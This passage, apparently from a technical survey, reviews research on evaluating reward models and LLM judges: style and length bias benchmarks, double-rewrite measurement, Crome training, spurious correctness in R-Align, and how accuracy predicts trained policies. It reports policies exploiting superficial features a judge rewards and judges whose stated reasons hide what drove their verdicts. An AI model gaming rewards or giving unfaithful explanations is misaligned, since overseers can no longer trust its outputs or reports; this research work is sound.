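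RM-Bench has about 1,300 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, the researchers used a jailbreak prompt to make it insert factual errors, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept one right and one wrong attempt. The safety pairs are less subtle, since one answer refuses and the other complies. Every answer appears in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings, lists and other formatting.

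Each right answer is compared with each wrong answer in nine combinations of style. In the three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the right answer is more elaborate, and in the three "hard" ones, the wrong answer is. A reward model that always prefers the more elaborate answer, and considers correctness only when the styles match, would score 100% on easy and normal comparisons and 0% on hard ones.

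| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% | 69.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% | 67.0% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model had the highest average score among the nearly 40 reward models the researchers tested, but it did worse than random guessing on hard comparisons, as did 12 others in the top 20. It scored 28.4% on hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% on those in code. Its overall average is high largely because it scored 95.7% on safety.

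The hard score can mislead when read alone. SOLAR has by far the best hard score in the top 20, but it does worse on easy comparisons than on hard ones, so it seems to have the opposite bias, towards short, plain answers. The gap between the easy and hard scores is a better guide to how much style matters, and the normal score to sensitivity.

Nemotron gives each answer several scores, including one for correctness and one for verbosity. When Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted these two scores against each other, the correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety. In mathematics and code, right and wrong answers largely overlapped, even though scoring correctness separately ought to make it easy to distinguish from verbosity.

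Scores have risen a good deal since 2024. Liu and colleagues report averages of 74.4% for their smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 82.6% for one with 8 billion. They list a generative reward model, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, at 83.9%, although some of its verdicts may be spuriously correct, meaning that the written reasons don't justify the right choice. Their figures for older models differ from those in the RM-Bench paper by up to 4 points, which is much less than the rise.

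But an average isn't enough to tell whether the effect of style has gone. A model with perfect easy and normal scores could average 82.6% while getting only 48% of the hard comparisons right. That combination is unlikely, but the separate scores are needed to rule it out.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

RM-Bench also illustrates a general problem with tests of style, because changing an answer's length can change its content. Its short chat answers average 40 tokens, and the detailed answers they summarise average about 350 to 400. A summary that short must leave out most of the content, possibly including the planted error. A reward model that scores the detailed version higher may be responding to length, to information, or to both.

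Measuring the effect of any one attribute on a reward model's scores is hard because other attributes may vary with it. Long answers in a dataset may also be more careful or better informed than short ones, so comparing the average scores of the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of length. Having a language model rewrite each answer to change only its length doesn't isolate it either, because language models make other changes too. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when told to change nothing except the attribute under test.

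Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting twice:

1. Take an answer and record whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result to restore the attribute.
4. Set the original aside, score the two rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
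5. Average the differences over many answers.

Comparing two rewrites of a text, instead of the original and one rewrite, should cancel out the unintended changes that rewriting introduces. Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that do. One such review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite, which started with "It was great", also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages drifted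 further from zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Fixing typos plausibly satisfies the first assumption. Length is a harder case, because a model has to invent material to lengthen an answer and discard material to shorten it. Since length cannot be changed on its own, the method estimates the effect of whatever GPT-4o does when told to make an answer longer or shorter.

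With that qualification, Reber and colleagues found that the estimated effect of length in several leading reward models was much smaller than simple averages implied. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. They also compared FsfairX with OffsetBias, a model whose developers tried to reduce several of FsfairX's supposed biases, including length. The improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and OffsetBias may have started to penalise complexity.

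This finding and RM-Bench's gaps between easy and hard, 43 points for FsfairX and 34 for OffsetBias, can both be true even though they seem to conflict. RM-Bench measures the combined effect of ten times the length, more information and more formatting, which is roughly the difference between answers that a reward model faces in practice. The double rewrite tries to isolate the effect of length. If much of the preference for longer answers is a preference for information, penalizing length will also penalize information.

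### Training on causes and ties

Measuring a bias doesn't remove it, and a developer may not know which biases to look for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a training method that uses a language model to list the qualities that ought to matter, such as accuracy and relevance, and needs no list of biases.

Crome adds two kinds of pairs to the ordinary preference data. The first kind, which the researchers call causal, trains the reward model to be sensitive to changes in quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash makes an answer better or worse in one listed respect, and the better version is labelled as preferred. In the paracetamol case, it might change 180 milligrams to 360 and leave the rest as it was.

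The other kind, called neutral, trains invariance. Crome takes two existing answers, pairs them with an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. If the question is about the capital of Peru, the two paracetamol answers are equally useless, so the longer one should not score higher. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 for a gap of one point and 1.13 for a gap of two.

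Training on tied answers to unrelated questions is a clever way to avoid rewriting for style, but a reward model could learn to give equal scores whenever both answers miss the question and still favour longer answers when they address it. Srivastava and colleagues still found that adding ties of any kind beat training on causal pairs alone. For altered text, the best variant instead used ties in which a language model rewrites the worse answer until its content matches the better one. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench.

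Srivastava and colleagues trained several reward models with this method, called Crome. One of them, which is built on Google's Gemma-2-9B and compares answers in pairs, scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The gain over RRM was largest on safety, at 12 points. On hard chat, Crome beat RRM in three of six combinations of base model and model type and lost in the other three.

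reWordBench had not been released, so the researchers rebuilt it with 23 transformations. Crome was more accurate than its rivals on 21 of them. Going from the original pairs to the altered ones, it lost 19.8% of its accuracy, and RRM lost 21.5%. By those figures, roughly three quarters of Crome's lead over RRM on altered text comes from being more accurate to begin with, and only a quarter from greater robustness.

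In the best-of-N tests, GPT-4 as judge preferred Crome's picks from four candidates in 28% of cases and the ordinary model's in 14%, with the rest tied. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. The margin grew only because ties became rarer, since Crome won about two thirds of the decided cases at every N. That is a solid advantage, but it is no evidence that Crome resists the odd, overrated answers that turn up in larger samples any better than it resists ordinary ones.

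### Length penalties in practice

Reward models can learn to prefer longer answers when the chosen answers in their training data are longer than the rejected ones. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Amazon researchers trained an open language model with 106 billion parameters, reports this pattern in three public preference datasets. Chosen answers average 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624 in votes from Chatbot Arena, compared with 439 and 373 in HelpSteer3 and 79 and 73 in Anthropic-HH. Some of the difference may reflect useful detail, and some may reflect raters' taste for answers that sound thorough or confident.

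The last training stage for Rufus-Air uses RLHF with an unmodified open reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that scored 82.6% on RM-Bench. Answers had grown longer over earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, so Chang and colleagues added a linear length penalty. The penalty lowers positive scores for answers that are too long and leaves negative scores unchanged.

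The penalty applies only to scores above zero, but zero has no special meaning in a Bradley–Terry model. If every answer to a prompt scores between −6 and −2, the penalty does nothing, however long the answers are, but if the same scores were ten points higher, the long answers would lose points. Chang and colleagues warn that such scores have no shared zero across datasets. On the Anthropic-HH data, whose prompts they used for this stage, the original chosen answers average −4.2. The penalty can therefore affect Rufus-Air's own answers only where they score above zero.

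After this stage, Rufus-Air's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Chang and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so the gains can't be attributed to it. Its use does show that in 2026 a team with a leading open reward model still didn't trust the model's scores to keep answers short.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, take the opposite approach and give the reward model each answer's length as an extra input, along with measures of toxicity, refusal and relevance. On Anthropic-HH, this raised the models' scores for distinguishing between chosen and rejected answers from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, where guessing gives 0.5. Length and the other features had weak effects individually, and the interactions between them mattered more. Information about length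 is therefore useful for predicting labels, but that doesn't settle whether a policy should be trained to satisfy the same preference.

### When style is part of quality

One objection to all these tests is that style is sometimes part of what people want. Numbered steps help someone following a recipe, and a frightened parent may need a calm tone as well as information. A reward model that ignored style would be worse, and a penalty on length would remove useful warnings along with padding.

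The objection is right about strict invariance, but most of the tests require less. reWordBench requires only that the reward model keep two answers in the same order, usually when the same change affects both. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, a model can give points for style as long as they don't outweigh an error. The dose-led model, which gives 0.4 points for polish, would pass both. RATE estimates how much an attribute adds to the score but sets no standard, so the designers decide whether that is too much.

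RM-Bench's rule that substance always comes first works well for medical doses and mathematics, but much less well for a poem or a letter of condolence, because nobody can separate what such a text expresses from how it is written. The right amount of credit for style also depends on where the answer will appear. Headings and bullet points help on a screen but are a nuisance when a voice assistant reads them aloud.

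Before these tests can run, someone must decide which differences are superficial, and that decision can be wrong. Suppose the longer of two answers about a child's paracetamol dose warns about liver damage. If the list of quality attributes contains only accuracy and relevance, the warning looks like padding, and a reward model trained on that list may learn to ignore it. A paediatric pharmacist would probably want the warning kept alongside the correct dose.

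## Whether a judge is right for the right reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of spurious correctness, which is a right verdict supported by reasons that do not justify it. A user tells a chatbot that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One answer sympathises and suggests ways to recover, in bullet points. The other explains the role of the amygdala in public speaking anxiety and advises more practice. A generative reward model correctly picks the kinder answer, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easier to scan.

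An accuracy benchmark would score this verdict as correct, because the kinder answer in this pair is also the one with bullet points. If the judge is going by bullet points, the error will appear only when the kinder answer lacks them or the other answer has them too, as will often happen among the policy's answers during RLHF. Training on the judge's verdicts would then lead the policy to add bullet points.

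A judge choosing between two answers can also easily be right by luck. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this task with mathematics, where there are many more possible answers. The models they tested very rarely reached a correct mathematical answer through invalid working, but often picked the better of two answers for a poor reason.

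### Label accuracy, spurious correctness and fidelity

Lai and colleagues use three measures. Label accuracy is ordinary pairwise accuracy. The spurious-correctness rate is the share of correct verdicts whose reasons fail a check. The fidelity score is the share of all verdicts that are correct and also pass the check. Suppose a judge gives these ten invented verdicts:

| Verdict | Written reason | Number |
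|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Names the decisive difference | 5 |
| Matches the label | Misses the decisive difference | 3 |
| Contradicts the label | Makes no difference to the score | 2 |

Its label accuracy is 8/10, or 80%. Its spurious-correctness rate is 3/8, or 37.5%, because only the eight correct verdicts count. Its fidelity score is 5/10, or 50%. In general,

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious-correctness rate})$$

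A second judge that gave eight correct verdicts, only one of them for a bad reason, would have the same label accuracy but a spurious-correctness rate of 12.5% and a fidelity score of 70%.

Lai and colleagues check a judge's reasons against a reference reason for each pair, which they get from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The HelpSteer3 dataset includes comments from human reviewers, which Gemini combines into one explanation. RewardBench 2 and the crowd votes in PPE have only labels, so Gemini receives the label and must explain why the preferred answer is better.

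Gemini then extracts the decisive factors from the reference, looks for them in the judge's reasoning, and grades the judge "correct" or "incorrect". A judge fails if its reasoning cites poor tone when the reference cites a mathematical error, or if it states only that one answer is "more detailed". The spurious-correctness rate therefore includes vague reasons as well as false ones.

### Two judges with similar accuracy

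Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B, a general language model from Alibaba, with RRM-32B, a larger model that its developers trained specifically to judge answers. (It is unrelated to the RRM training method that Crome's developers used as a baseline.)

| Benchmark | Label accuracy: Qwen3-14B, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1%, 74.7% | 40.0%, 59.0% |
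| RewardBench 2 | 87.9%, 88.5% | 20.1%, 36.7% |
| PPE crowd votes | 65.2%, 65.1% | 36.9%, 62.4% |

The RewardBench 2 figures come from splitting each best-of-four item into three pairs, so they are not comparable with official scores.

They then used each judge to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. An answer also earned −1 if it was longer than the fixed one by more than a set limit, which ranged from 40% to 60% depending on length, so padding alone is unlikely to explain the results.

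The reward rose steadily in both runs. Lai and colleagues also tested the policies periodically on general conversation, science and mathematics, code, and instruction following. The average score kept improving under Qwen3-14B but collapsed under RRM-32B.

The policy receives only the judge's +1 or −1, not its reasons, so a bad reason can do harm only if it reflects a bad criterion that the judge also applies to other answers. Lai and colleagues think this happened, and that the policy learned to exploit superficial features that RRM-32B rewarded. That is plausible, but the two judges also differ in size and training, and one pair of runs can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the quality of their reasons.

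### Evidence from more judges

Lai and colleagues trained policies with several other judges and correlated the policies' average results with the judges' fidelity and label accuracy. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Across the three benchmarks, the correlations were 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity but only 0.22 to 0.38 for label accuracy.

These correlations appear to be calculated from only seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, has a large effect on the results. Without it, the published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlation on every benchmark, but the gap is much smaller, and six judges are too few to measure it well.

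Lai and colleagues provide a better comparison by training two judges from the same Qwen3 model. They rewarded one for every correct verdict and the other only for correct verdicts whose reasons also passed the check. They call the second method R-Align. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the two judges' label accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 points on all three benchmarks, so accuracy can hardly explain any difference between their policies.

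| | Verdict-only judge, 8B | R-Align judge, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| Spurious correctness on PPE crowd votes | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Policy's average on eight tests (53.9 before training) | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The R-Align judge's policy did better on six of the eight tests. It did worse on a test of long conversations and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where its score fell from 32.0 before training to 26.9. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the policies averaged 59.4 for the verdict-only judge and 61.7 for R-Align. But the verdict-only 14B judge's policy scored slightly higher than the original Qwen3-14B's, 59.4 against 59.1, even though the verdict-only judge has lower fidelity on every benchmark.

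Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using reasons written by people. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, they used GPT-5 to split the HelpSteer3 reviewers' comments into separate points, and measured how many of those points a judge also found. For one pair of answers, the user had asked for advertisements with a limit of 100, which the reviewers took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3-mini preferred the right answer because it was labelled "Under 100 Characters" and used emoji. The larger o3 preferred it because the other answer exceeded the limit and left out the product's name.

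They also trained a judge on verdicts alone, and the share of the reviewers' points that it made fell from 25% to 21%. Also rewarding the judge for matching the reviewers' reasons raised that share to 37%. After verdict-only training, 62% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other, up from 18% before training.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained one policy with each judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the policy scored 41.1% before training, 62.0% after training with the verdict-only judge, and 69.1% after training with the judge that had also learned from reasons. On hard prompts, the two trained policies scored 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping margins of error. Neither policy collapsed, so poor reasons don't always ruin a policy, but here they seem to have made training less effective.

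### How reliable the check is

In the R-Align comparison, Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference reasons and grades how well each judge's reasons match them, and it also gets the best results of any judge. Its spurious-correctness rate is 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on the PPE crowd votes. Its label accuracy on the crowd votes is only 62.7%, lower than Qwen3-14B's, so the near-perfect match between its reasons and the reference there may largely reflect agreement with itself. Bias towards Google's models can't explain the whole ranking, though, because OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended thinking beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three datasets.

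Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's grading against human judgement on 53 HelpSteer3 items for which Qwen3-14B had given the correct verdict. People decided whether Qwen's reason agreed with the reference, and Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against theirs. F1 combines missed matches and false matches into one number with a maximum of 1. A grader that passed every reason would score 0.75 if 60% of them really matched, which is the share Gemini found for this judge on the whole benchmark. So 0.90 is good but less impressive than it sounds, and it comes from one judge on one dataset.

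The human check also assumed that the reference reasons were correct. This matters most where Gemini wrote them from a label alone. Gemini was instructed to support the label in every case and, if the answers had no important differences, to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justified the preference. If a crowd voter preferred the double dose of paracetamol, Gemini would have to argue for it, and a judge would have to repeat that argument to pass.

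The results depend heavily on the source of the reference. Lai and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro's spurious-correctness rate on HelpSteer3 at 12.4%. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the model's critiques directly with the human ones in the same dataset and found that 26.1% of its correct verdicts had flawed critiques. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that even the best models identified only about 40% of the reviewers' points, but their test is stricter because it also counts points that didn't decide the verdict.

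Judging critiques without a reference works badly. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as sound or unsound and asked language models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time by itself, and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human reviewer. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. This supports using references, particularly human ones, but they are expensive to collect.

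A judge can also have a good reason that differs from the reference. For the paracetamol question, it might reject answer A for not showing how the dose follows from the child's weight, while the only reason in the reference is that the dose is double the limit. Lai and colleagues accept this objection in principle, but reply that strong models rarely fail the check, so good judges must usually arrive at the same reasons. That reply would be more convincing if a model from a different company, or a panel of people, had written the references.

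### Whether the written reason produced the verdict

A judge's stated reason can match the reference perfectly without being what led to the verdict. A judge might choose the kinder answer because of its bullet points and then write about empathy, since a good explanation would mention it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the decision, which the fidelity score doesn't measure, despite its name.

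One way to test faithfulness is to add information that should be irrelevant and see whether it changes the verdict without appearing in the explanation. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added invented labels to pairs of answers, such as when each was written or whether its author was educated, then swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged. Six judges each assessed 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories under every arrangement of labels.

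GPT-4o chose the first explanation 30 percentage points more often when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were reversed, and it never mentioned the date. A date is arguably relevant to a factual explanation, which may be outdated, but it is less relevant to fiction. On stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of GPT-4o and Gemini, likewise found that the models never acknowledged such labels.

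A judge's mention of a label doesn't prove that the label affected its choice. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of the reasons it gave when judging factual explanations, but swapping the labels barely changed its choices.

These results don't transfer directly to R-Align. Marioriyad and colleagues told the judges to give their choice before a brief reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. The judges in R-Align write their analysis before the verdict, so the analysis could influence it. All six of Marioriyad's judges are also old by the standards of late 2026.

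In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) examined judges' explanations as well as their verdicts. They showed judges pairs of summaries with true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. The labels affected both verdicts and explanations, and one of their measures tracks how far an explanation drifts even when the verdict stays the same. Judges became much more stable when they had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, before giving any scores, and could not edit the notes afterwards.

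Stability under changing labels is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it. A judge that always picks the answer with bullet points would pass, because changing the labels doesn't move the bullet points. A format swap like the one in reWordBench would test faithfulness more directly. If moving the bullet points to the cold answer changed the verdict, formatting must have mattered, whatever the judge wrote about empathy.

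Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. The second run has the same two answers in the opposite order. In 39 of 41 judges, patching at some depth in the network changed the verdict on most of the 8 to 12 pairs tested. Patching can show where in the network the verdict forms, but it can't identify the criterion, because the copied state may combine information about empathy, formatting and everything else the network has computed.

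The fidelity score still has some use. A judge that can name the decisive difference between two answers has at least detected it, and may therefore handle unfamiliar answers better, even if its explanation is partly a rationalisation. But a high score doesn't prove that the judge used the criterion it named.

### Inspecting reward models that write no reasons

An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, so the closest substitute for an explanation is to see which answers it scores highest and lowest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open models near the top of RewardBench in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

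Two models from the same developer gave very different results. One, based on Gemma 2, gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The other, based on Llama 3.2, scored "freedom" above "love" and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both also gave low scores to words for minority groups, including "blacks" in the first model and "homosexuals" in the second. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers used to train models to be harmless. A pairwise benchmark would probably not reveal this, because the better answer in a pair rarely depends on a single word.

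The comparison with people used about 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two items they rank higher, from some 7,500 things, people and concepts. The models' rankings were closer to each other than to the visitors' ranking. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.55 between models and 0.29 between models and visitors. "Black people" ranked around 200th among the visitors and around 6,600th on average among the models. Some disagreement is to be expected because the visitors were self-selected and saw pictures, but that gap is too large to dismiss.

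There are too many longer answers to score them all, so Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. For the Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring three-token answer it found to the same question was "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it. That answer scored 9.4, while the highest-scoring single token, "LOVE", scored 4.6. From that gap, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 99% of labellers would prefer the three-token answer.

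A developer could use such a search to find candidate flaws before training a policy. But a high-scoring string may never appear if the starting model is very unlikely to write it and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to that model. Christian and colleagues did not train policies on these reward models, so nobody yet knows which of the oddities they found would affect the answers people see.

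## How well benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers use accuracy benchmarks mainly to decide which reward model to train a policy on. That only works if more accurate reward models lead to better policies. Several research teams have tested this by optimising answers against many reward models and comparing the results with the models' accuracy. They find that more accurate reward models usually produce better results, but the relationship is stronger for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning, and it can vanish among reward models that are all fairly good.

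### Policy regret

Policy regret is the quality lost by training on the reward model instead of on the gold reward, which is the experiment's stand-in for intended quality. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it for policies within the same KL divergence of the starting model:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best} - \text{achieved}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

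"Achieved" is the average gold reward of the policy trained on the reward model. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach within that distance. Regret is 0 when the trained policy matches the best average and 1 when it matches the worst.

Nobody can find the best possible policy, and it is hard to make two training runs stop at the same KL divergence. Wen and colleagues therefore estimate regret with the normalised drop ratio. They train one policy on the gold reward and another on the reward model under test, with the same settings, and compare the gains in gold reward:

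$$\text{normalised drop ratio} = \frac{\text{reward-model-trained} - \text{start}}{\text{gold-trained} - \text{start}}$$

Suppose the starting policy has an average gold reward of 1.0, training on the gold reward raises it to 3.0, and training on the reward model raises it to 2.0. The ratio is (2.0 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 1.0), or 0.5, so training on the reward model produced half the gain of training on the gold reward. Despite the name, a higher ratio means less loss. The ratio is negative if training leaves the policy worse than it started. For example, a final gold reward of 0.6 would give −0.2.

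### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues made ten reward models of varying quality by training copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each copy. Each model then served as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 pairings. A reward model's accuracy in a pairing is how often it orders the answers in RewardBench the same way as the gold model.

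They optimised answers with best-of-N at N = 1,280, which required scoring about 35 million answers, and, separately, with PPO without a KL penalty.

| | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between accuracy and the drop ratio | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Spearman's correlation, like Kendall's, compares two rankings. The last row measures how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate reward model. Its value would be 1 if that model always produced the best policy and 0.5 if its policy always came second. Picking one of the nine models at random would give about 0.31.

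These results come from favourable conditions, because the gold model that graded the policies also labelled the accuracy test. Bad labels therefore can't explain why the correlation is below 1.

Wen and colleagues then changed the accuracy test to see what would make it more predictive. Taking all the test answers from the model they were about to optimise didn't reliably help. The correlation was 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's original mixture. The answers came from the policy before training, and PPO without a penalty can soon move the policy to answers of a different kind, so this result may not conflict with the concern that off-policy answers make a test misleading.

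The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. The most predictive pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO optimises more aggressively, so the reward model compares good answers for more of the run. A benchmark made up of pairs with obviously bad answers would miss the comparisons that PPO depends on.

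The correlation also depended on the subject of the prompts. For best-of-N, the drop ratio on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics but only 0.24 with accuracy on code. With PPO, the correlation was only 0.15 even with accuracy on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suspect that different kinds of prompts affect each other when one policy trains on all of them.

Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains were smaller than the variation between random samples of test answers, which was about 0.04. When the researchers held the number of human comparisons constant, the extra answers brought no significant benefit for PPO.

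A moderate KL penalty made PPO results easier to predict from benchmark accuracy. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, although the policy trained with the most accurate reward model ranked first less often. The main experiment gave 0.61 for what appears to be the same set-up as the no-penalty run, so differences of a few hundredths between such correlations probably mean little.

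### Why equal accuracy can produce unequal policies

Wen and colleagues explain regret through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In the simplest version, the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent random noise:

$$r = r^* + z$$

Both parts follow a bell curve, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ for the gold reward and $\sigma$ for the noise. The derivation has two steps:

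1. The reward model puts two answers in the wrong order when the difference in noise outweighs the true difference in quality and points the other way. Accuracy therefore depends only on how large the noise is relative to the gold reward.
2. An answer with a high score probably had some lucky noise. If the policy's answers score $c$ on average, their expected gold reward is only $c$ multiplied by $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2)$.

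Wen and colleagues link the two quantities numerically, but the share of the score that reflects intended quality can also be calculated exactly as $\sin^2(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2}))$, where $a$ is the benchmark accuracy.

| Accuracy | Share of the score that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

If all errors were independent bell-curve noise, two reward models with equal accuracy would always give equal results. But the measurements included outliers that don't fit the formula. As best-of-N selected from larger samples, the gold reward hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every reward model tested, even at similar accuracy. Independent noise never produces such a fall, because the expected gold reward still rises with the score, only more slowly. The gold reward falls only when errors are concentrated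 in the answers that optimisation selects, and average accuracy doesn't show where the errors are.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine the location of errors for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest form of their theory, each answer gets a push towards higher or lower probability:

$$\text{push} = \text{probability of the answer} \times (\text{its score} - \text{average score})$$

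When a reward model overrates an answer that the policy almost never gives, the error has little effect on training because the first factor, the answer's probability, is tiny. An error also tends to be harmless if the answer's score stays below the average, since training will still make that answer rarer.

Some reward model errors even help, because accurate rewards can keep a policy on mediocre answers. Suppose that when a parent asks about paracetamol, the policy gives a useless answer 59% of the time, tells the parent to ask a pharmacist 40% of the time, and gives the correct dose 1% of the time. The gold rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average is 0.21. The push towards an answer is its probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.4 × 0.29, or 0.116, for "ask a pharmacist" and 0.01 × 0.79, or 0.008, for the correct dose. Training at first favours the mediocre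 answer about fifteen times as strongly, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck on such answers for an arbitrarily long time.

Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives "ask a pharmacist" a score of 0. The average drops to 0.01, and training makes only the correct dose more likely. A benchmark pair comparing the pharmacist answer with a useless one would count that score as an error.

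The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also tested versions of accuracy that weight each wrong ordering by its likely harm to training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these weighted versions usually predicted the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Nine policies judged by people

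Frick and colleagues tested their benchmark, PPE, against human votes. They chose nine well-known reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one and needs no scores during training.

The starting model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's top-ranked answer became the chosen answer, and another answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. Chatbot Arena then hosted the nine policies and three unmodified models for six days in September 2024, and users cast 12,190 votes.

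The table shows each policy's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, alongside its reward model's accuracy on PPE's questions with checkable answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Policy's Elo rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
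| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| *None (untrained policy)* | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
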